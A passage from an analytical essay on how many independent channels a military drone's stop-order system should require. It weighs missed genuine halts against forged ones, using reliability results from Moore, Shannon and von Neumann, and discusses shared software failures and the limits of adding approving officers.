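Let s be the chance that a commander needs to stop a mission, and a the chance that the enemy tries to forge a stop order during it. As in the rule for silence, R is the cost of a missed stop and H the cost of a false one. Changing from two channels to any one raises the share of genuine orders that get through by 2.7 percentage points, but raises the share of forgeries that work by 2.9 points. The looser rule is therefore better when

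sR > 1.09 × aH.

If commanders need to stop 5 per cent of missions and the enemy attempts a forgery on 20 per cent, the looser rule is better only if a missed stop is at least 4.4 times as bad as a false one. The choice also depends on how often the enemy attempts forgery, for which there are no good published counts. People who think attempts are rare will prefer the looser rule, while those who expect them in every battle will usually prefer two channels.

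The two sides should find it easier to agree about the strictest rule, which requires all three channels. It is better than requiring two only if aH is more than about 800 times sR, so even someone who cares mainly about resilience should usually reject it, unless the force almost never needs to stop.

They also disagree about how long a halt lasts and how much harm it does. If a unit can detect a false order and resume within two minutes, H is small when the unit is attacking a parked truck but may be enormous when it is an air defence battery. A government that expects its communication links to survive in wartime can also keep its forces easy to stop for longer.

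### Is the conflict inherent?

Two results from the 1950s suggest that making a force easier for its commanders to stop mostly doesn't have to make it easier for its enemy to stop. A relay, an electrically operated switch, can fail to close when it should or close when it shouldn't, much as a drone can miss a genuine stop order or obey a false one. *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) showed that engineers can build a more reliable circuit from unreliable relays by using enough of them in the right arrangement. The mathematician John von Neumann proved something similar for computing machines that take a majority vote among duplicate parts, even when the parts that count the votes can fail. In his example, as described in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958), each voting part is wrong once in 200 times, but replacing it with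 a network of 60,000 such parts reduces the error rate to 10⁻²⁰.

A drone needs far fewer parts. With five independent channels like those above and a rule requiring three, 99.1 per cent of genuine orders would get through and only about one forgery attempt in 100,000 would work. Adding channels makes genuine orders less likely to fail and forgeries less likely to work, so in this case designers can reduce the conflict by spending more.

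But this reasoning assumes that the parts fail independently, an assumption that *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) states. Under a majority rule, if 15 per cent of failures and successful forgeries are shared between channels, at least 1.5 per cent of genuine orders will fail and at least 0.15 per cent of forgery attempts will succeed, however many channels the designers add. Software makes shared failures more likely. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, explains that engineers could usually assume that shared failures in older analogue protection systems came from slow processes such as corrosion. They can't assume this about software, because one error can affect every copy at once.

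Adding people can cause problems too. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that extra guards may make a nuclear plant less secure, partly because any of them might be working for the enemy. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that this is a reason to plan the guard force carefully, not proof that more guards wouldn't help. The same applies to approving officers. A second officer is useful if he checks the facts separately, but adds little if he reads the same screen and trusts the first.

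Better engineering can't remove the part of the conflict that concerns legitimate authority. An officer who can stop an unlawful attack within seconds can stop a lawful defence just as quickly, and both orders carry a valid signature. A government can require a second officer's approval, but that officer can then block an order to stop an unlawful attack.
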